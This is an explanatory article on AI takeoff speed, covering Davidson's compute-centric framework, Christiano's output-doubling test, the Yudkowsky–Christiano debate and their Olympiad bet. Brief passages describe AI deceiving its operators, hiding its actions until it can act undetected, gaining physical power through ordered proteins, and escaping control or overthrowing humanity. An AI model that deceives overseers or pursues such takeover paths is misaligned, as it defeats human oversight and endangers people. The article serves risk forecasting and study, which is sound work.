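# AI takeoff speed: how long the step from partial to full automation of human tasks might take

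## What takeoff speed means and how it is measured

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive tasks to doing all of them. Takeoff speed is measured by the calendar length of that period, so a fast takeoff is a short one. Timelines, by contrast, are forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published examples of both. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a timeline in which they expected AI good enough to replace all of a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, included a takeoff that went from the full automation of coding to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) within a year, according to Lifland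 and Kokotajlo (2026) in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

AI Impacts, a research group, loosely describes takeoff as AI going from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. To measure how long this takes, forecasters have to choose a start and end point, and they have chosen different ones. Their estimates therefore differ partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they are measuring different intervals. The blogger Zvi similarly complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people were talking about different things in a wave of revised forecasts in November 2026.

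The best-known attempt to estimate takeoff speed numerically is *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Most of the terms below are Davidson's.

### Why the length matters

The length of takeoff is the time people have to notice what is happening, test the systems and respond. Suppose AI systems start to deceive the people who run them while still too weak to do lasting harm. Researchers could study the deception, try remedies and argue about rules if much stronger systems were ten years off, but they could do hardly any of this in six months. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* calls such early evidence of danger "warning shots". It adds that safety research on those weaker systems would probably be unusually valuable, since they would resemble the dangerous ones more closely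 than earlier systems do.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a similar case with rough estimates. Safety researchers who can see what kind of AI they are dealing with might do work several times more valuable than researchers who have to guess. Wider public alarm might matter even more, because they thought the total amount of safety work could grow perhaps a hundredfold or more if concern about AI spread as concern about climate change has. A slow takeoff would also give competitors time to catch up with the leading developer, which makes it less likely that one company or country ends up with overwhelming power, though they were not sure that a world of many rival AI developers is better overall. They concluded that people should try to make takeoff slow but aim today's safety research at a fast takeoff, where so little other work will get done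 that each extra piece counts for more.

Takeoff speed matters for institutions as well as laboratories. Legislatures and courts rely on long deliberation and trial and error, and Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid enough change would not leave time for either.

If the difficulty of building AI that can do everything is held fixed, a slower takeoff brings that AI sooner, because partly capable systems spend longer helping to develop it. A long takeoff therefore gives more years of warning, but those years may start earlier than they otherwise would.

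According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), people who fear a rogue superintelligence used to expect it in perhaps a decade and now speak of the next few years, though many of their premises remain hotly contested.

### From human level to superintelligence

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition of takeoff as the time from human-level AI to radically superintelligent AI. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, describes his three categories of takeoff, which are slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), and fast (minutes to days). Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

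Behind the categories stands a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, first because success attracts money and talent, and then because the AI itself would do most of the work of improving AI. If recalcitrance stays flat or falls in the meantime, progress accelerates. The guide is sceptical of this argument because rising effort is common in technology and rarely lets one project get far ahead of the rest of the world.

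Bostrom's definition is hard to apply because both its start and end points are unclear. Computers have long been superhuman at some tasks and very poor at others, so there may be no particular day on which AI "reaches human level". It is just as hard to say how capable an AI must be to count as superintelligent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore offered two possible end points: AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas, or a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. These could be reached years apart.

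Usage has also changed since 2014. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra describes a "slow" takeoff as one that leads from automated science to an unrecognisable world within years, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

Davidson measures takeoff speed from an earlier starting point, as the number of years between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. Davidson focuses on this period because people disagree more about it than about what follows. On this view, the open question is how long the world will have AI that falls short of human ability but already has enormous effects.

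"Human-level to full-task" is a loose name for this interval and misleading if taken literally, because AI reaches human level across all tasks only at the end. At the start, AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive work. Forecasters often call the end point artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI, as one system or many, that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Bostrom measures takeoff from roughly this point, where Davidson's measure ends.

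A cognitive task, for Davidson, is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. That covers nearly all office work and a good deal else. A plumber who works out where a leak is coming from and decides what to try next is doing cognitive tasks, even though turning the wrench is not one. Tasks count in proportion to what people earned by doing them in 2020:

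weight of a task = pay that all workers earn while doing it ÷ pay that all workers earn

If 1% of the world's wages in 2020 paid for time spent writing emails, then email makes up 1% of the total. The weights stay fixed at 2020, so kinds of work invented since then are not counted. Davidson concedes that the percentage is hard to measure in practice.

Davidson calls the choice of 20% as the starting point fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through a few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, which would be little evidence of its general ability. By 50% it might already be transforming the world, so the measurement would start too late. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of that pays for human labour, so a fifth of the labour is worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson thinks this estimate is a bit high, because many tasks mix thinking with physical work.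 The world would also gain that much only if businesses used AI wherever doing so was profitable.

### Able to do a task, able to automate it

AI can "readily" perform a task if an organisation would profit from making the necessary changes to its software and working routines, and could finish them within a year if it made them a priority. For example, handling an insurer's claims would count if connecting the AI to the firm's files would take three months and save money, but not if the firm would first have to spend three years rebuilding its records, however capable the AI.

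Automating a task takes more than being able to perform it, because there must be enough copies of the AI to replace everyone who does the work. In Davidson's example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI could automate email only when the available computers could run enough copies to write more than a billion equally useful ones. In an extreme case, AI might be able to perform half of all cognitive tasks while the world had the computing power to run only one copy, and almost everyone would keep their job. In Davidson's simulations, a shortage of computing power for running AI seldom holds automation back, so AI can usually automate tasks soon after it can perform them. The definition of AGI is based on performing tasks, while the main measure of takeoff speed is based on automating them.

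A companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, explains that the yardstick measures what AI could do if organisations adopted it, which Davidson calls capabilities takeoff. Impact takeoff, the growth of AI's actual effect on the world, can come later because of regulation, caution and ordinary delays in adoption.

### Effective compute and orders of magnitude

To forecast how long takeoff lasts, Davidson needs a scale on which to place both the AI that could do 20% of tasks and the AI that could do them all. The scale is effective compute. Developers create a modern AI system by training it, which means running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on large amounts of data. Better algorithms get the same ability out of fewer operations. Effective compute combines the two:

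effective compute = physical computation × efficiency of the algorithms

If algorithms improve tenfold between 2020 and 2025, one operation in 2025 does as much as ten did in 2020, so a developer who uses the same computers for the same time has ten times the effective compute.

Because the quantities grow so much, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A training run with 100 times the computation and algorithms 10 times as efficient has 1,000 times the effective compute, or three orders of magnitude more. The length of takeoff then depends on how many orders of magnitude separate the 20% mark from the 100% mark and how quickly developers add them. Forecasts made this way assume that more effective compute reliably yields more capable AI, with no need for a wholly new approach, and there is little reason to trust them if that assumption is wrong.

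### Doubling times of world output

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring takeoff speed by world economic output, which requires no judgement about what AI can do. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. There should likewise be an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% for the world economy in recent decades. A slow takeoff would therefore bring several years of growth with no modern precedent before the first year in which output doubled.

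The *Takeoff speeds report* restates the idea as a ratio between each doubling time and the next. If output took 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. Davidson treats ratios of four or more as fast and ratios of two or less as slow. In the four doublings between 1100 and 1913, which include the industrial revolution, each ratio was between about 2 and 3. In the five doublings since, every ratio was below 2. Davidson guessed that the AI transition would have a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, with a better than one-in-five chance of a ratio above 8.

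The four years in Christiano's test describe how fast the economy grows at one stage, while the four years that people sometimes quote from Davidson's model are an estimate of how long takeoff lasts. Takeoff as a whole could last much longer than Christiano's four years or, by Davidson's measure, less. Davidson's best guess for the distance between the 20% and 100% marks is four orders of magnitude, which is not a length of time.

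Output is a poor gauge of AI itself. It lags behind ability, so dangerous systems could exist before the statistics show anything unusual. Physical limits can also hold it down, since ten times as many AI systems cannot build ten times as many houses without more materials and machines. And a smooth rise in AI's contribution can still count as a fast takeoff. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a case where AI substitutes perfectly for people, so that world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from one to three times human output, which raises the total from two to four times human output. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to the level of human output. With ordinary human growth added, the total slightly more than doubled, so the takeoff just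 qualifies as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do, and the economy has grown by only about a quarter in the four years before that. This takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output rises just as smoothly.

The word "slow" is confusing because many writers who follow Christiano use it to mean smooth, a usage that *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticizes, and a smooth takeoff may take very little time. Christiano himself did not rule out a fast takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as the leading defender of gradual takeoff, but one who gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In November 2026, Christiano expected much faster gains in AI ability within a year or two (Christiano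 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

Cotra prefers to measure takeoff speed by progress in physical technology. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft would make in each calendar year if AI took over all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. People who agree on the date of AGI can give answers ranging from barely more than one year to centuries.

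### The range of current answers

The shortest forecasts are of months. In the fastest simulations in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), superintelligence follows within months of AI that can do all AI research, though this period starts well after Davidson's 20% mark. Davidson forecasts a few years from that mark, and his model gives three, four or five depending on the run. Many sceptics expect automated research to speed up science only modestly or not at all, which roughly implies a takeoff of decades. Even Davidson left a one-in-ten chance that takeoff would last more than twenty years.

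## Whether AI ability grows gradually or jumps

Forecasts that takeoff will take years, including Davidson's, assume that AI's ability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute and research effort. If one new idea instead brought decades of progress at once, AI might go from performing a fifth of cognitive tasks to performing all of them in weeks, even if that had seemed to require many orders of magnitude more effective compute.

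The idea of a sudden rise in AI ability goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the idea at length in late 2008. Paul Christiano later became Yudkowsky's main opponent.

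### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden rise

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, set out what has to be true for a sudden takeoff:

1. An AI can make large gains by doing better computer science than the people who built it.
2. It can make them on computers it already has or can quickly rent, without waiting for new chip factories.
3. It can use each gain to find the next, until it is far ahead of any human.
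4. It can then gain great physical power from existing technology, for example by ordering custom proteins from laboratories and using them to build molecular machines.

How fast the AI improves depends on how much further improvement each gain makes possible. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons appear after a delay. Without the delayed neutrons, a k of 1.0006 would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. An increase of about 0.6% in k would therefore have made the reaction unmanageable. Although Yudkowsky did not mean that minds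 behave like uranium, the example shows how a smooth change in a cause can have an abrupt effect.

For AI, a k below 1 means that self-improvement peters out. A k slightly above 1 gives steady growth like the world economy's, but faster. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed the summary. On this view, any one AI is tiny beside an economy of seven billion people, so most progress in AI comes from outside that system, and growth speeds up gradually until the economy takes between a month and a year to double. Yudkowsky himself expected a k well above 1 and very quick reinvestment. He thought almost any AI would either be stuck or be able to keep improving itself quickly. He left open how long that self-improvement would take, from seconds to years.

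One reason to expect such high returns is that the human mind is poorly suited to much of what people now use it for. Most people, for example, cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Yudkowsky saw no reason why improvement should suddenly become hard just beyond the human level.

### Christiano's case for a gradual rise

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. That earlier AI would bring almost as much economic growth and military power, so superintelligence would arrive in a world that AI had already transformed.

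Yudkowsky worked through the essay passage by passage in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano about it. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) both accept that technology develops in small steps, but they disagree about whether a small step in design can make a huge difference to what a system does.

Christiano's argument for gradual growth is partly economic. He argues that if someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone else would have had a financial incentive to raise half as much, train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and collect enormous profits for six months.

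Yudkowsky replied that a system with 19 of the 20 key ideas need not have 95% of the ability. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, contained little that was new to AI but still broke the trend in computer Go. A year before Bitcoin, no currency with nearly all of its ideas had attracted a tenth as many transactions. Smooth growth in ability could also have sudden effects. For example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. Weaker AI might also never transform the economy, because regulation and slow institutions would keep it out of most industries. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ended.

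Christiano thought AlphaGo was a smaller jump than it looked. DeepMind had put a large team on a problem that single programmers used to work on, and he guessed, without knowing the details, that a plot of skill against research spending would look much smoother. Progress can jump like this when a problem has been neglected. But he expected that by the time AI can transform the economy, the industry will have spent trillions of dollars looking for improvements, leaving few easy ones to find.

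Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and to need something like a year at that point to become twice as useful. He thought it would be odd if AI overtook people only once it could double its ability in ten seconds. Yudkowsky answered that AI which is mediocre at improving AI might come only a month, or even an hour, before AI which is great at it, because near k = 1 a tiny improvement can have a huge effect. Christiano did think a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people held back from using AI in AI research and then one day changed their minds.

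Christiano's argument is strongest where many companies spend heavily and can sell each improvement. It is much weaker for a method that only one group has thought of, or one that has no commercial use until it works completely.

### Chimpanzees and humans

The best-known evidence for a jump is the step from chimpanzees to humans. Chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design, yet they have developed nothing close to the technology that took humans to the Moon. Evolution shaped human brains for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, but the same brains can also do nuclear physics. Yudkowsky concludes that a fairly small design change can bring ability in many fields at once, and that AI researchers may come across a similar one.

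Yudkowsky also argues that the benefits of a bigger brain did not tail off as our ancestors evolved. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being worth much, brains should have shrunk to save energy whenever evolution found a more efficient way to do the same mental work. Instead they grew, and are now about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. This is evidence against the idea that each further gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, though he admits it reveals little about the exact size of the returns.

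Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness or for scientific ability, so their failure at science is no surprise. Engineers do select for usefulness at every stage, so they should find weak forms of general ability early and improve them step by step. Yudkowsky answers that this explains how AI might differ from evolution but does not show that it will. He argues that a design that opens up many fields at once is possible regardless of what evolution selected for.

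Astral Codex Ten describes a version of the argument that Davidson devised to get around Christiano's objection. In this version, evolution selects for speed all along and produces cheetahs and falcons, then by chance a rather slow ape that invents the car and the rocket. Speed would then leap upwards even though evolution had been selecting for it. Davidson judged evidence of this sort two to three times as likely in a world where some new technique could make AI vastly better within months, which would raise a 10% belief in such a jump to between 18% and 25%. Davidson treated this as a fairly small update. Nobody has watched evolution select for speed, the case would be only one example, and AI research is not a single enormous training run.

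Yudkowsky himself raises another objection, that much of the human advantage may come from language, which lets knowledge build up across people and generations. A species makes that gain only once, and AI that learns from human writing has presumably received much of it already. Yudkowsky counters that people pass on knowledge very inefficiently. AI systems could copy whole skills to one another, so much may be left to gain.

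### Jumps in the history of technology

The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of how often jumps happen. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) measures a jump by how many years ahead of the past trend a result arrived. For example, if a quantity stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year, reaching 800 five years later is 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years. The researchers examined 38 trends and found jumps of more than ten years in 20 of them. Only ten events produced a jump of over a century that clearly stood out from the earlier trend. The researchers had picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so the rate for technology in general should be lower.

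*A prior for technological discontinuities* puts the number of technologies with big jumps lower, at four in 50. Its author found 12 but assumed that only a third of them would survive closer study, and thought that even four might be too high.

The atomic bomb is the clearest of the ten events in the AI Impacts study. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They drew on a newly discovered source of energy, relied on a chain reaction that needs a minimum amount of material to start, and received far more government funding than earlier explosives. Even so, AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

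Some other jumps happened when a smooth trend crossed a threshold. Aircraft became steadily faster after 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When they first did so in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the fastest liners, and the record jumped by more than three centuries' worth of progress at the previous rate. The first intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957. Grace points out that someone who followed the trend in rocket speed could plausibly have predicted it.

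The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern*, a very large nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of schedule if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was already accelerating. Since AI progress may accelerate too, the same advance could count as a jump or as part of an accelerating trend. One critic in the discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects to explaining away historical jumps by choosing a convenient measure and time window.

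Yudkowsky distrusts forecasts based on past cases, because people choose different sets of cases and get different answers, and because an AI that can redesign itself may resemble none of them. Still, the historical studies are the only evidence here that includes a count of past jumps. They suggest that large jumps are uncommon, and that a new physical principle or a threshold makes them more likely.

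### Smooth curves and sudden successes

Broad measures of AI ability have risen fairly smoothly. AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found no such jump in the error rate of AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the neural network boom in 2012, though it had only two years of earlier competition results from which to estimate a trend. Christiano argued in 2021 that language models also improve steadily as developers scale them up. He thought the important question was whether people build the first version of a system before or after it would be a very big deal, and said that so far they had built it somewhat before.

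Success at a particular task can still come suddenly. For example, if a job has ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong, an AI that gets each step right half the time will finish the job about once in a thousand tries. At 90% per step it finishes 35% of the time, and at 99% about 90% of the time. The AI goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding, even though its underlying skill improves gradually. Davidson's measure covers all cognitive tasks, so many sudden successes at different times can add up to a smooth rise. The measure would jump only if AI became able to do a large share of tasks at once.

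Yudkowsky thinks AI ability can jump suddenly. He remarked that many abilities seemed to appear together between GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models. He also doubted that anyone can measure real progress in AI, and asked what the vertical axis on a graph of it would be. Even a smooth curve offers little reassurance if nobody knows which point on it corresponds to, say, an AI that can escape human control.

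### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question on which their predictions for the next few years differed. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that it would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more.

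Christiano and Yudkowsky bet credibility rather than money. A gold medal would count as one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor, because he had thought it twice as likely as Christiano did. No gold would count as only about an eighth of a bit in Christiano's favor, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%, a ratio of about 1.1.

In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI's model worked under the same rules as the human contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or other tools.

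Christiano had written beforehand that losing the bet might move him from a 30% to a 50% chance of a hard (very sudden) takeoff. A loss would suggest that progress depends more on how much effort people make than on gradual scaling. Some of what happened fits that reading. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that three people at OpenAI had started the project only a few months earlier, and *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* relays the company's statement that it had not built the model specially for the contest.

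But the models were not far ahead of earlier ones. The research group Epoch AI found in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five problems they solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve. By May, Google's Deep Think had solved a harder one from the American national contest. In 2024, Google's AlphaProof had solved four of the six Olympiad problems, including one harder than any of these five. The sixth problem in 2025 was exceptionally hard, and neither model solved it. Epoch AI thought the main advance was in reliability, because each model had produced five complete proofs without a second attempt. Alexander Wei of OpenAI described steady progress through tests that take the best humans about 0.1, 1, 10 and then 100 minutes per problem.

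The result of the bet is good evidence that Christiano underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but weak evidence that AI ability jumps. He had warned that the bet would provide little evidence about progress in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated proofs and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

### Why gradual does not mean slow

Davidson tentatively puts the chance of a jump around the human range at about 6%, based on personal judgement. He defines a jump as more than ten years of progress, at earlier rates, on a single occasion. He finds the specific arguments for jumps unconvincing but does not dismiss them, and they are the main reason he adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year.

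Davidson agrees with Christiano that takeoff will probably be continuous, but thinks it could still be short. Astral Codex Ten compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but steep.

Christiano himself sketched a rise of this kind in 2021. Once AI has doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, the total would be 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, which never exceeds 12. The pattern would have to break before the 12 months were up, but AI could improve a great deal first.

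In a post for Planned Obsolescence, Davidson explains one source of the acceleration. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. He estimated that the chips that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 could run it on about 300,000 tasks at once. If each new generation has ten times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and ten times as much training data, it takes 100 times as much computing power to train but only ten times as much to run. The number of tasks the training chips can handle then grows tenfold per generation, reaching tens of millions after two. If the model at that point were as good at AI research as the company's few hundred human researchers, the research workforce would grow about 100,000-fold.

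Davidson was unsure how much faster progress would then be. His best guess was that AI could go from expert level at AI research to being able to overthrow humanity in less than a year, with no break in the trend. Companies could choose not to use AI to speed up AI research, but he expected the speed-up to tempt them.

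## How far apart partial and full automation are, and how fast the distance shrinks

For a takeoff without jumps, Davidson estimates the length with a simple sum:

takeoff time ≈ effective compute gap ÷ average speed of crossing it

The effective compute gap is the distance between the 20% and 100% marks. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, which means that reaching 100% takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as reaching 20%, but he finds anything from one to eight plausible. The speed is the number of orders of magnitude by which the effective compute of the largest training run grows each year. At half an order of magnitude a year, a gap of one takes two years to cross, a gap of four takes eight years, and a gap of eight takes 16.

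The roboticist Hans Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and AI as a rising tide that covers lowlands such as arithmetic first and peaks such as science last. In Davidson's version, the area of each piece of land represents what people earned from that kind of task in 2020. Takeoff begins when a fifth of the land is under water and ends when all of it is. The gap is how far the water has to rise in between.

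### Evidence on the size of the gap

The *Takeoff speeds report* goes through eight kinds of evidence and gives each a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Gap it suggests, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training needed for AGI | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Weakness of existing AI | Lowers that limit to about 9 | 3 |
| Differences between kinds of task | About 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Gains within one kind of task | About 5 | 3 |
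| Brain size across species | About 3, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Brain size among people | 2 to 3, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |
| Length of tasks | More than 5 | 2 |

As long as existing AI falls short of the 20% mark, the gap must be smaller than the distance from existing AI to AGI. In mid-2022, the largest known training run, for Google's language model PaLM, had used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Davidson's median guess was that AGI would take 10³⁶ operations with the algorithms of 2020, between 11 and 12 orders of magnitude more. He also thought that a run 300 times the size of PaLM's would still not reach 20%, which lowers the upper limit on the gap to about nine orders of magnitude.

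This limit is only as reliable as the estimate of 10³⁶ operations, which Davidson adapted from Ajeya Cotra's comparisons between AI and biological brains. His best guess for the gap would fall to two or three orders of magnitude if AGI needed only 10³⁰ operations, and rise to five or six if it needed 10³⁸ or more.

The limit has also come down since 2022. Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms had become three times as efficient every year since 2020, that run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations at 2020 efficiency, which is seven orders of magnitude short of Davidson's figure for AGI. If they had become ten times as efficient every year, it was about four orders of magnitude short. At the faster rate, either the gap is no larger than Davidson's best guess, or AGI needs more than 10³⁶ operations,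 or AI had already passed the 20% mark.

#### Gains between models and between tasks

OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times (2.5 orders of magnitude) as much effective compute to train as GPT-2. From his impression of the difference between these two early models, Davidson guessed that AI able to do a fifth of language-based work would need two more increases of that size to do all of it. He lowered the resulting five orders of magnitude to about four because later training methods gain more from each increase in compute.

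Tests of language models suggest a similar figure. The researcher Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of GPT models on a range of tests. In his extrapolation, the last test to be mostly solved needed four or five orders of magnitude more training than the first. Davidson subtracted one or two orders of magnitude to account for better training methods and for a test that was too similar to the models' training. He then added two because paid work varies much more in difficulty than tests, which people design to be neither trivial nor hopeless for current AI. The result is about five orders of magnitude, but the corrections are nearly as large as the distance he was trying to measure.

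Some abilities also take much more computation to learn than others. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, was about the same size as the first GPT model but took roughly 20,000 times as much computation to train. AlphaStar learned largely by playing, while GPT learned by predicting text. If some jobs need training like AlphaStar's, the gap between partial and full automation could be as wide as eight orders of magnitude.

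The distance can be much shorter within a single skill. Davidson calculated that four to nine doublings of training computation, or only one to three orders of magnitude, separate a middling amateur Go player from the best in the world. A reviewer of Davidson's work rejects this kind of evidence in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. AI crossed the whole human range in Go before it had begun to do most other jobs, so the range within one skill can be far narrower than the distance between the easiest paid task and the hardest. The range can also overstate that distance, since only the very best Go players make a living from the game.

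#### Brain size

Human brains can do about three times as much computation as chimpanzee brains. Davidson allowed another factor of three for better "software". If the step from chimpanzee to human is enough to cross the gap between partial and full automation, the gap is one or two orders of magnitude. He also considered rats, whose brains are about a hundredth the size of ours. If rats bred for the purpose could do a fifth of human cognitive work, which he thought was not crazy, the gap would be four to six orders of magnitude.

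Differences in brain size and IQ among people give another estimate of the gap. Studies suggest that a brain 10% larger goes with an IQ about 4.5 points higher. Increasing a brain's size by 10% 24 times makes it ten times as large, which at that rate would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. An AI model ten times as large takes about 100 times as much computation to train, because it also needs more data, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. The reviewer would halve this to one order of magnitude, since people with bigger brains do not get more experience to learn from.

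Davidson himself calls this extrapolation heroic. Nobody has seen the relationship hold over anything like a tenfold range, and AI's strengths follow a different pattern from a person's. A pocket calculator, for example, can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 cannot do mentally. Primate brains share a basic design, so a growing primate brain might overtake people at nearly everything at about the same time. AI has a different design and will probably overtake people at some tasks long before others. The brain comparisons are therefore better evidence of how small the gap could be than of how large it is.

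#### Automating part of a job

An AI that can write a presentation from a neatly formatted plan is of little use if somebody first has to produce the plan in that format. Firms may therefore get little from AI until it can do nearly all of a job.

Davidson gives an example with 100 small tasks. Every job uses 90 of them, but firms can bring AI into a job only once it can do 80 of those 90. If AI learns the tasks one by one in random order, it will have learned about 89 of the 100 before firms can use it much at all. The amount of work firms could readily automate would then go from very little to everything in the short time AI took to learn the remaining 11 or so, even though it had been learning steadily.

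This is a good reason to expect a smaller gap, but it does not show how much smaller. The reviewer also doubted that a smaller gap is a good substitute for modelling the delays directly. Reorganising an office may take months however capable the AI is.

#### The length of tasks

Long tasks may take more compute to learn. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while a model learning to run a project might have to wait months. Cotra used the term "horizon length" for the amount of experience needed to judge whether a change to a model has helped, and assumed that training compute rises in proportion to it. Under this assumption, increasing the horizon length from ten seconds to a month would add about five orders of magnitude to training compute, and increasing it from one second to a year would add 7.5.

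Davidson gave this argument little weight because he was unsure the concept was useful and thought AI at the 20% mark might already need fairly long horizons. Cotra's term is easy to confuse with the time horizon that evaluators measure today, which is the length of task a finished model can complete.

#### Why four is only a guess

Davidson arrived at four orders of magnitude partly by taking a weighted average of these estimates. The reviewer objected that several of them are lower limits, and that averaging lower limits doesn't give an estimate of the gap. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two and another that it is at least four, then it is at least four, and the average of three is too low. The differences may also add up. If language tasks span four orders of magnitude and learning by trial and error adds another four, the easiest and hardest tasks could be more than eight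 apart.

The objection is good. The comparisons between different kinds of task most closely measure what Davidson wants to know, and they suggest five or more. The brain comparisons lower the average, but they leave out most of the variety that makes the gap wide. The best reason to keep the estimate as low as four is that automating half a job is difficult in practice.

### What sets the speed

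The effective compute of a training run is the efficiency of the software, times the computation each dollar buys, times the number of dollars spent. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

growth of effective compute = growth of software efficiency + growth of computation per dollar + growth of spending on the largest run

Adding the growth rates of factors that multiply together gives the exact combined rate if the rates are continuous, meaning that they compound at every moment. At a continuous rate of 110% a year, a quantity triples in a year. At 230%, it grows tenfold, so dividing a rate by 230% gives orders of magnitude per year. In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, software efficiency and computation per dollar each grow by 40% a year and spending grows by 30%. The total is 110%, or about half an order of magnitude a year, so closing a gap of six orders of magnitude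 would take about 13 years.

Davidson's forecast assumes that companies and governments will "wake up" to what AI is worth, probably before 20% automation, and then invest as fast as they can.

#### Spending

Spending on the largest run can grow because the world buys more AI chips or because one developer uses a larger share of them. Davidson guessed that worldwide spending on chips would grow by about 22% a year, doubling roughly every three years. He based this on the growth of chip makers, the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory, and munitions production in the Second World War, which mostly grew by 20% to 45% a year.

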